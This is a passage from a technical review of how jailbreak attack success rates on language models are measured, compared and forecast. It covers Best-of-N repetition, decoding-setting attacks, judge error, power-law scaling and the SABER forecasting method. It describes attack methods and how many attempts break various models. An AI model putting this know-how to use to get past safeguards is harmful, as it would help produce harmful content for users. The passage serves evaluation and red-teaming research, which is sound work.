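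Two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR measures its own quantity accurately (measurement validity). Drawing more responses can't fix a comparison that lacks conceptual coherence, just as enrolling more patients in a study wouldn't turn a two-year survival rate into a three-year survival rate.

In the 2023 paper *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues varied the decoding settings, such as the temperature, instead of searching for attack text. They drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, for 392 responses per request. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and a separate classifier decided whether it was harmful. They reported an attack success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for the automated attack GCG,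 and concluded that their method was more effective.

For GCG, however, they ran 500 search steps on each request and then drew a single response to the final prompt. The 89% was roughly the rate of getting at least one harmful response in 392 draws, while the 31% was the rate for a single draw. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a prompt that produces a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 draws. They suggest that a fairer test would have also given GCG 392 attempts, using the prompts it produced during its search.

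They then reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, using the same 100 requests from the MaliciousInstruct dataset. For each request they drew 49 responses at each of the 49 settings, or about 240,000 responses per model. They also added two higher temperatures. This let them separate the effect of the settings from the effect of making many attempts.

On the 13B model, the mean rate stayed at around 20% in all but the highest-temperature settings, while the any-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more varied responses. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests, but more requests went from a p of practically zero to a small positive one. Many more requests could therefore fail at least once in 49 tries, even though the average hardly moved.

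In effect, raising the temperature made the model behave less like attack B and more like attack A. If 20 of 100 requests always fail and the other 80 never do, both the mean rate and the any-of-49 rate are 20%. If each of the 100 requests fails with probability 0.2 on every attempt, the mean rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate is nearly 100%. Chen and colleagues had found something similar in programming. One of their smaller models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt per problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100.

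Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the decoding settings don't raise the ASR by themselves, and that the increase comes from combining varied responses with an any-of-k rule. This fits the 13B results well. On the 7B model, the mean rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so the settings seem to have made harmful responses more common there too. An attacker who can retry benefits from a higher any-of-49 rate whatever its cause. Huang and colleagues found a real weakness, but they didn't show that exploiting it was a better attack than GCG.

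### Comparing an attack with plain repetition

Extra attempts alone can raise the any-of-k rate, so a new attack should have to beat the unchanged request given the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreaks using about 50 attempts each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. Repeating each unchanged request 50 times at temperature 2.0 gave 83%.

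The two experiments used different judges, and there is reason to think the 83% is too high. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judging methods. With 100 responses, it rose to 100% under a rule that looked for refusal phrases, 80% under the classifier from Huang and colleagues, and 50% under a larger model with detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the responses and put the rate at about 42%, which the team describes as an informal estimate.

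Chouldechova and colleagues used the same classifier that gave 80% here, and at temperature 2.0 a model is more likely to produce incoherent text that misleads a judge. Even so, going from 0% to roughly 42% without any attack is a large increase, and a paper that compares its jailbreak's best of many attempts with a single plain request will attribute all of that increase to the jailbreak.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B, an older open model. DeepInception had an ASR of 32% with one response per request, while an attack that rewrites the request reached 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The second comparison is also imperfect, because the limit cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, and the researchers didn't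 repeat the experiment to see how much the results varied. Even so, the reversal shows that a ranking means little unless it states how many responses each attack could use.

### One name for several rules

Papers may use the same name for different counting rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known study uses "Top-1 ASR" to mean the any-of-k rate, where each request can succeed with a different attack prompt, while another uses it to mean the success rate of the single attack template that works best across all requests. The first rate is always at least as high as the second on the same data, and can be much higher.

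Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They tried nine settings of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning.

| Attack and target model | Mean over all settings | Best single setting | At least one setting works |
|---|---|---|---|
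| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

Papers usually report the middle column. Maple and colleagues argue that it overstates how well the attack typically works and understates how many requests are vulnerable to it, and they want researchers to report all three columns. That seems sensible, but the last column has the same problem as the comparison with GCG. Trying 36 settings gives the attack 36 chances, so part of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from the extra draws rather than the variety of settings. To separate the two effects, a tester would also have to run the best setting 36 times.

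### When the rule is right but the measurement is wrong

Two ASRs that use the same counting rule can still mislead if the requests or the judge are poor. Chu and colleagues presented the ten requests in their "political activities" category as violations of OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read them and judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly wouldn't for two. They judged the other seven borderline, so a high ASR on such a list is weak evidence about safety.

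The effect of judge errors on a one-response ASR follows from a short formula. Let α be the true rate of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Using the same judge for every model doesn't make a comparison fair, even if the judge is equally accurate on each. Suppose two models both give harmful responses half of the time. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, the expected ASR is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, the expected ASR is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, but the first appears 14 percentage points worse. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's two error rates separately for each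 model and each attack, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do.

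## How does risk grow with the number of attempts?

An attacker with a script can try one request thousands of times. Testing 159 requests with three attacks on two models, at 10,000 attempts each, would take nearly ten million responses. Testers therefore make perhaps 100 attempts per request and forecast the any-of-k rate for a much larger k. The accuracy of the forecast depends mostly on how p varies between requests, and especially on the requests whose p is close to zero.

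### Ten thousand attempts per request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times. Each attempt sampled one response at temperature 1 to a new version of the request, with small random changes that left its meaning readable. Here p is the chance that one attempt works, averaged over the possible versions. A request counted as broken if any attempt on it produced a harmful response. A model flagged harmful responses, and the researchers read every one it flagged.

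The researchers eventually got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they sent each request once in its original wording, Claude gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 and Gemini to none. The first 100 attempts alone succeeded on 50% of the requests with GPT-4o, for about $9 in fees, and on 41% with Claude. Over 500 attempts, varying the wording produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as repeating the same wording, although a version that had worked once usually failed when the researchers sent it again.

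Those models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the text attack on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. With 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 93% of the requests according to one judge and 89% according to another. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 98% and 88%. Both models are small, so these results are weak evidence of how a current flagship model would hold up.

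Hughes and colleagues noticed that the success rate grew in a regular way. Writing ASR for the any-of-k rate, they fitted

−log(ASR) = a · k^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. When the ASR is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken (at an ASR of 90% it is 0.105). The formula is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in k divides the left-hand side by the same factor. Claude's rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 imply that b is about 0.28 and the factor about 1.9.

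The researchers then fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the success rate at 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts missed by 4.4 percentage points on average. The average error was 4.6 points when image and audio attacks, which stopped at 7,200 attempts, were included. The forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attacks ended up with high success rates.

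A few curves, including those for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, seemed to level off near the end. Hughes and colleagues attributed this to their procedure, which stopped attacking a request once the judging model flagged a response. If a human reviewer later overruled the flag, the request counted as unbroken, even though more attempts might have broken it.

### Why unequal requests slow the growth

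Jailbreaks of Claude succeeded on 41% of the 159 requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. If every request had the same probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the 41% would have risen to 99.5% within 1,000 attempts.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. The paper reexamines the Best-of-N data and finds that individual requests did follow this curve, even where the average over all requests followed a much slower power law. The average falls more slowly because the easy requests break within a few attempts, leaving harder and harder ones.

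A standard way to describe unequal requests is to assume that their values of p follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

f(p) = p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean is α / (α + β). The parameter α controls how many requests have a p close to zero, and a smaller α means more of them.

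To get the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts, average (1 − p)^k over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

share unbroken = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large k, the second bracket is close to k^(−α), so

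share unbroken ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

After k attempts, most unbroken requests have p below about 1/k. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p that small is proportional to k^(−α), which explains the exponent.

For example, α = 0.5 and β = 4.5 give a mean of 0.1. The table compares the any-of-k rate for these requests with the rate when every request has p = 0.1.

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 0.1 | p varies, with the same mean |
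|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 79.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 93.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 97.9% |

A one-response test can't distinguish the two columns. In the varied set, about 23% of the requests have a p below 1%, and these make up most of the requests still unbroken after 100 attempts. Beyond 100 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

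Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b for any distribution, Beta or not, whose density near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). Under mild conditions, a power law also implies a density of that shape. This accounts for the one clear exception in the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, where the success rate rose faster than any power law. The researchers point out that every request on that model succeeded at least once within the sampling budget. The model therefore had no group of requests that almost never succeed to slow the average down.

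### Forecasting from 100 attempts

Feng and colleagues turned the Beta model into a forecasting method called SABER. The tester makes n attempts on each request, records the number of successes c, and looks for the α and β that make all the counts most likely. For one request, the probability of c successes is

C(n, c) · B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

Fitting the counts this way allows for the luck in each of them. A request with no successes in 100 attempts might have a p of 0.01, 0.001 or less, and the formula takes all of these into account. The recommended version of SABER then starts from the any-of-n rate in the test and extends it:

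unbroken after k ≈ (unbroken after n) · (n / k)^α

In the example above, 20.2% of the requests were unbroken after 100 attempts and α was 0.5. The formula predicts 6.4% after 1,000 attempts, and the exact value is 6.5%.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues made a naive forecast that used the observed success rate, c/n, in place of p. If a request had no successes in 100 attempts, this forecast puts its risk at zero for any number of attempts.

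They tested both methods on the 159 HarmBench requests, using 100 attempts per request to forecast results at 1,000. The tests covered 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The attacks were the random text variants; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that weakens refusals; and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges.

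| Attack | Measured any-of-1,000 rate | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text variants | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |

Over the 12 combinations, SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the naive forecasts by 12.04. (A separate comparison in the same paper gives 1.8 and 9.4 for the same budgets.) Using 100 attempts per request instead of 1,000 reduces the number of responses from 159,000 to 15,900. With 50 attempts per request, SABER's average error rose only to 2.3 points.

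The first two attacks in the table show why a forecast needs α as well as a single success rate. ADV-LLM worked more often than the text variants with one attempt, but the variants overtook it at 15 attempts and were 17 points ahead at 1,000.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given rate. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that the text variants would break 95% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B after 466 attempts, and the measured number was 484. Jailbreak-R1 needed 320 on the same model, against a forecast of 382. (The paper says here that a small α makes risk grow quickly. Its own formula shows the opposite: a small α means slow growth.)

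*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) had already used the Beta fit with the same likelihood. It also explains the problems with the more common method of drawing a straight line through the success rates on logarithmic axes. The points on the line all come from the same responses, so their errors are linked, and some points are much noisier than others. The slope at small numbers of attempts may also differ from the slope at large numbers. Suppose the unbroken share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 15.3% at ten, and a straight line through those two points predicts 0.4% at 1,000. The true share is 2.6%, because by then almost all of it comes from the second term, which shrinks slowly.

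Kazdan and colleagues also suggest dividing the testing budget unevenly among requests. For large k, whether a request's p is 0.25 or 0.75 makes almost no difference, because at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed either way. Their program therefore uses each new attempt on a request that looks hard and has had few attempts so far. On simulated data, this helped most when there were many easy requests and a few very hard ones. On their real datasets, they found it difficult to separate the benefit of uneven sampling from that of the better fit.

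### When the forecast breaks

SABER's main test covers a tenfold increase in attempts. Predicting risk beyond that range depends on the shape of the distribution near p = 0, which a small test measures worst. For example, 100 attempts would usually produce no successes whether p were one in 10,000 or zero.

The long-run forecast depends on whether some requests can never break. A Beta distribution gives no request exactly zero chance of success, so it implies that every request will eventually break. Hughes and colleagues likewise think their trends suggest that the attack might eventually break any request. But a filter may block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of the requests can never break, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which derives the same power law for mathematics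 and coding problems, includes a similar ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, a tester needs enough attempts to see the curve flatten.

The exponent may also change as attempts accumulate. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli fitted several growth curves to results from 100 variants per request on two small Qwen models, then checked the curves against results from 10,000. He argues that p is closer to log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with fewer requests extremely close to zero than in a Beta distribution. The unbroken share then falls slowly at first and faster later, so the exponent is not fixed. In his data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred.

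His model's estimate of the unbroken share was off by a factor of at most about 1.2. SABER's Beta fit was off by a factor of 1.3 to 2, and a straight power law by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and judge. A twofold error matters less when few requests are left unbroken, since it might mean forecasting a 98% success rate when the true rate is 99%. But if the exponent rises, a forecast with a fixed exponent makes the target model look safer than it is. SABER's results are some evidence of this, because its forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two.

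The evidence for the log-normal shape is still limited. Biroli mostly added random noise to the model's internal numerical representation of the request, which users of a commercial service can't do. His main judge was also inaccurate. On one model, a human reader agreed with only 14% of its "harmful" labels. The result held when he repeated the analysis with a stricter judge, whose "harmful" labels the reader agreed with 79% of the time. His statistical model has five parameters and SABER's has two, but the extra parameters don't automatically make it better at predicting results for attempts outside the fit.

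### From a power law to an exponential

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) claim that the unbroken share falls as a power law as attempts increase without an attack, but falls exponentially when strong enough attack text is added to the request.

Their basic argument is short. Let p_min be the lowest success probability that any request has. They assume that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of the safest possible behaviour is about c · ε^ν, where c and ν are constants. They then prove that for large k

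share unbroken ≈ c · Γ(ν + 1) · (1 − p_min)^k · k^(−ν)

If some requests have p arbitrarily close to zero, p_min is zero, the exponential factor equals 1, and only the power law remains. The Beta distribution is an example, with ν equal to α. If the hardest request has p = 0.01, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000. The curve therefore changes from a power law to an exponential at around 1/p_min attempts.

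The proof assumes that requests are distributed in this way, but doesn't show that real ones are. Halder and colleagues also assume that the k responses are independent draws under the same conditions. To explain where such a distribution could come from, they analyse a simplified "language" with two tokens, using the physics of disordered magnets. They represent the attack as a magnetic field that pulls the output towards unsafe text. In the limit of very long outputs, a weak field gives a power law and a strong one gives an exponential. The argument for the strong field needs a further assumption about how much the results vary, which they support with simulations.

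They then sampled open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using attack text from two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN. On Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 32B, the unbroken share fell much faster with attack text, and more attack text tended to increase both fitted constants, ν and the exponential rate. On Llama 3.2 3B, most requests without attack text drew a safe response almost every time. Under GCG, the highest probability of a safe response was about 0.9, so even the requests that were hardest to break drew an unsafe response about one time in ten.

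The theory matches the measurements only in the general shape of the curves. The physics model doesn't predict the constants for any real language model. Halder and colleagues also attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they list it only in a comparison of judging methods. The growth curves include one commercial model, which kept to the power law under attack. The paper labels it "GPT-Turbo-4.5", which isn't in its list of commercial models, so it is unclear which model this was.

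Biroli offers a more mundane explanation for the exponential. Any test has a finite number of requests, and one of them is the hardest. Once attempts at all the others have succeeded, the average depends only on that request and must fall exponentially, whatever the wider population of requests looks like. When he took random subsets of his 400 requests, the curves for larger subsets became exponential later, as this explanation predicts.

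The objection is correct that an exponential tail in a test doesn't show that every possible request has a p above some minimum, but this doesn't rule out the effect that Halder and colleagues describe. Biroli's experiments used random variations, and he says his model doesn't cover search attacks such as GCG. Raising the p of the hardest tested requests from nearly zero to about 0.1 is a real change, and an attacker would then need only a few dozen attempts to break almost all of them. Harder requests may exist outside the test set. A tester could look for them by adding requests and seeing whether the switch to exponential growth moves to a higher k.

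### Many different requests instead of many retries

The forecasts so far cover an attacker who repeats the same request. A developer may instead want to know whether any of the next 100,000 different requests will draw a harmful response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, addresses this question.

If request i has success probability p_i and the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful response is

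1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The chance of getting at least one harmful response can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one. If 100,000 requests each have a 0.005% chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is 99.3%. More often, most of the risk comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to produce a harmful response, and a small test is unlikely to include them.

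Jones and colleagues forecast these high values with extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in 100 years from a shorter record. They estimate p for each test request and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall in a roughly straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the worst of 100,000 requests, they find the score on the line that one request in 100,000 should exceed.

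They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and versions of them without safety training. Another model generated 100,000 requests for each substance. Sampling enough responses to all of them would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from its token probabilities. This probability is much lower than the chance of getting any harmful answer at all.

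The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They missed by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some very large misses raised that average, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

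A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecast of the highest p was off by 0.17 on average, and it was right in 75% of cases about whether any request would have a p above 0.5.

SABER's forecast depends mainly on the requests with the lowest p, because those take a persistent attacker the most attempts, while the extreme-value forecast depends on those with the highest p, because they produce the first failures when many people each ask once. The two methods' error figures can't be compared directly, since SABER predicts a share of requests and Jones and colleagues mostly predict the probability for a single request. Jones and colleagues' task is also harder in one respect, because they have to use ten data points to forecast the behaviour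 of requests that nobody has written yet.

Both methods assume that later requests resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't learn from their failures. A change of attack can quickly make a forecast obsolete. Using random variants, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 attempts per request to break 74% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they combined the variants with another known attack, which had broken only 6.3% of the requests by itself, they reached the same rate in 274 attempts.

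## How can randomness help to find techniques that work on most samples?

Random variation makes any single test less reliable, but it also gives testers more information than a fixed response would. If a model always answered a prompt the same way, each test of an attack or a fix would give only a yes or no. Because responses vary, a tester can send the prompt 20 times and estimate p from the number of harmful responses. The estimate can show that a technique has changed the model's behavior even when its usual answer stays the same.

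### A graded score for each prompt

Take again the invented model that can open a response with only two tokens: "I", which always leads to a refusal, and "Here", which leads to a harmful answer 80% of the time. "I" has a score of 3 and "Here" starts at 0. Suppose a tester tries attacks that raise the score of "Here".

| Score of "Here" | Opening token under greedy decoding | p at temperature 1 |
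|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I" | 3.8% |
| 2 | "I" | 21.5% |
| 2.9 | "I" | 38.0% |
| 3.1 | "Here" | 42.0% |
| 6 | "Here" | 76.2% |

With greedy decoding, the tester sees no difference as the score rises from 0 to 2.9 and p increases tenfold, then sees the model's answer change completely between 2.9 and 3.1, where p barely moves. Sampling at temperature 1 shows p rising steadily, so the tester can tell that an attack with a score of 2 is worth developing. Sampling also helps a developer who is testing fixes. A fix that lowers the score from 2.9 to 2 nearly halves the harmful responses, but greedy decoding would show no effect.

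A small sample gives a rough score. Twenty responses to a prompt with p = 0.2 will usually include between one and seven harmful ones, so 20 responses are enough to distinguish p = 0.02 from p = 0.8 but not p = 0.2 from p = 0.3.

Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can also get a graded score without drawing any responses, by tracking the probability of "Here". This works when the tester knows which text to look for, but harm depends on the whole response. A tester can also run greedy decoding on 1,000 prompts and report the share on which the technique works, which grades the technique as a whole. But each prompt still gets only a yes or no, so the result doesn't show whether the technique nearly worked on the rest.

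### Why a prompt that worked once often fails the next time

Many attacks, such as Best-of-N, which sends random variants of a request, stop as soon as something works. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful Best-of-N prompt 100 more times at temperature 1. The text prompts drew a harmful response only 30% of the time on average, the image prompts 25% and the audio prompts 15%. (The paper's introduction gives an overall figure of about 20%.) For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

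The disappointment comes from selecting prompts because they succeeded once. That success is partly due to the prompt and partly to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next attempt. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 prompts once each, all with p = 0.02. About 20 will succeed. If the researcher reports those 20 as jailbreaks, every reported prompt will have worked so far, but together they will succeed on only about 2% of later attempts.

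When p varies between prompts, one success does carry some information. A prompt with a high p is more likely to succeed and so more likely to end up in the collection. If a tester tries each prompt once, the average p of the prompts that work is

(average of p²) / (average of p)

This equals the ordinary average if all the prompts have the same p, and is higher if they differ.

The Best-of-N results fit the second case. Extending the growth curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet back to a single attempt suggests that a random variant worked about 4% of the time, while the variants that the search found worked 46% of the time. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliable patterns. They are right that most of the prompts are unreliable, but the gap between 4% and 46% is too large for luck alone, so some wordings did weaken the model much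 more than others.

The researchers also repeated the prompts at temperature zero, where most of them worked either nearly every time or almost never. A tester therefore learns little from repeating a prompt at temperature zero after seeing the first response. A prompt with a 55% chance of working at temperature 1 and one with a 95% chance could both appear to work every time at temperature zero. The average success rate was slightly higher than at temperature 1, at 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A caption in the paper gives averages of 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at zero, but the six models listed beside it average 29% and 33%.

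Picking the best of many results can overstate the success rate of a whole technique, as well as that of a single prompt. Suppose an attack has 36 settings that all work on exactly half of requests, and a researcher tests each setting on 100 requests. Chance alone will give the best setting a score of about 60%. Maple and colleagues found much larger differences than this between the settings of real attacks, so their best settings' scores weren't just luck. Even so, a researcher who picks the best of many settings should test it again on new samples before reporting its success rate.

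### Asking for a second success

Retesting the prompts that succeed is the least compute-intensive way to guard against lucky draws. Suppose that 5% of candidate prompts are strong, with p = 0.8, and the other 95% are weak, with p = 0.02. The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates when a filter drops each one at its first failure.

| Successes in a row | Strong candidates left | Weak candidates left | Share that are strong |
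|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 2 | 32 | 0.4 | 99% |

After one success, a candidate is 68% likely to be strong, and after two it is 99% likely. The second round adds only 59 responses to the 1,000 in the first.

The odds that a candidate is strong start at 1 to 19. A strong candidate is 40 times as likely to succeed as a weak one (0.8 divided by 0.02), so each success multiplies the odds by 40, to about 2 to 1 after one success and 84 to 1 after two.

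The filter also discards 18 of the 50 strong candidates over two rounds, because a prompt with p = 0.8 fails one time in five. To keep more of them, a tester can send each candidate that passed the first round ten more times and keep those that succeed at least five times. That would retain nearly all of the 40 strong ones that passed.

How many successes a tester needs depends on the mix of strong and weak candidates. If only one candidate in 1,000 is strong, a prompt that has worked once is only 4% likely to be strong. Two successes raise this to 62% and three to 98%. Real candidates also have a range of values of p, not just two. If these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average p of the survivors is 67% after one success, 75% after two and 92% after ten. Two successes are enough to weed out very weak prompts, but not to distinguish good prompts from mediocre ones.

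Repeating an attack doesn't remove errors that the judge makes every time. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less widely used language. A rule that checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, the most for any of their eight attacks, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions counted four, the fewest. The researchers read the 50 responses selected for one of the target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal, so the phrase rule would count the attack as a success however many times a tester repeated it.

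### The same filter for fixes

A developer can filter candidate fixes in the same way. Suppose an attack prompt has p = 0.8 and the developer tries many small changes to the model's instructions. Of these, 5% lower p to 0.02 and the rest leave it unchanged. The developer samples one response with each change and keeps the change if the model refuses.

One refusal is weaker evidence for a fix than one success was for an attack, because the model refuses 20% of the time even when the fix does nothing. A fix has a 21% chance of being good after one refusal, 56% after two, 86% after three and 99% after five. The filter keeps 90% of good fixes through five rounds.

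This is a quick way to discard fixes that don't work, but it reveals little about rare failures. Suppose one fix leaves p at 0.02 and another leaves it at 0.0001. The better fix will almost always produce ten refusals in a row, but the worse one will also do so 82% of the time. If the two were equally common to begin with, a fix that produces ten refusals has only a 55% chance of being the better one. Over a million attempts, the worse fix would let through about 20,000 harmful responses and the better one about 100.

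The filter also tests a fix only against the prompts the developer used. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on an attack's best-known setting may patch that setting but leave requests vulnerable to other versions of the attack.

### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues built a filter of this kind into several existing attacks in *The Great Pretender* (May 2026). They wanted to know why jailbreak prompts with high published success rates often fail when retried. Their all-of-k rule, called Consistency for Attack Success, counts a prompt only if the judge returns a harmful verdict all k times.

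They apply the rule at two points. During the search, an attack accepts a prompt only after k harmful verdicts in a row, rather than after the first, as is usual. After the search, they evaluate each accepted prompt again and count it only if it passes k more times. They test k = 1, 5 and 10 at both points, with four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo), five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the judge Llama Guard.

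Raising the number of verdicts in the final evaluation from one to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the attacks. PAIR, for example, dropped from 96% to 80%. Making the search stricter, also by going from one verdict to ten, raised the share of prompts that passed all ten final verdicts by 12 to 30 points.

Another experiment in the paper undermines this apparent evidence for filtering. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, requiring ten harmful verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one, for every combination of attack, model and judge. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused the whole drop in success rate.

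If that is right, the drop doesn't measure how often the model would give another harmful response. If the testers had drawn a new response for each verdict, the rate should have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge, unless every prompt had a p of exactly 0 or 1. The flat curves suggest that the judge was labelling the same response ten times. The paper's description of the final evaluation mostly fits this, because it mentions repeated calls to the judge, but the abstract presents the result as what happens when a jailbreak prompt has to succeed on more than one attempt.

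If an attack counts as successful only when all ten judge verdicts are "harmful", a little noise in the judge can greatly lower the measured success rate, even when the model's responses stay the same. Crescendo's success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0, but 32% with ten verdicts at temperature 1. A judge that labelled each successful response harmful 90% of the time would cut the rate to about 30%, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35, and 0.35 × 86% is about 30%.

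The gain from stricter searching is harder to interpret. According to the paper, each candidate prompt goes to the model k times, each with a new seed, which would filter out lucky responses as well as lucky verdicts. But the researchers measured the gain with a noisy judge, so part of it must come from choosing clear-cut responses that the judge labels the same way every time. To separate the two effects, they could have drawn ten new responses to each accepted prompt and labelled them with the judge at temperature zero.

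Some of the paper's figures also disagree with each other:

- The abstract gives a drop of up to 30 points from stricter evaluation, but the results give 12 to 24. The figure of 30 matches the largest gain from stricter searching.
- The list of contributions says that a higher judge temperature inflates success rates by up to 54 points. The results show a fall of 54 points.
- The main text refers to a set of ten prompts, while the appendix calculates its margins of error for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each.

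The last of these matters most. Ten prompts with five seeds make 50 runs, so a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. With 5,000 runs, the margin would be 1.4 points. The success rates quoted in the results (96%, 80%, 86% and 32%) are all even numbers, which is consistent with 50 runs worth two points each. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because five runs on the same prompt aren't independent.

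Monteuuis and colleagues recommend using more than five verdicts and reporting both that number and the judge's temperature. Reporting both is sensible, but setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the same noise with a single call, and the tester can use the saved calls to get new responses from the model. Hughes and colleagues provide better evidence that jailbreak prompts often succeed by luck, because they sent each prompt to the model again.

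### Optimising for the average

A filter can only select from the prompts a search produces. Searching for high average success from the start is more direct, and researchers did this with image recognition before chatbots were common.

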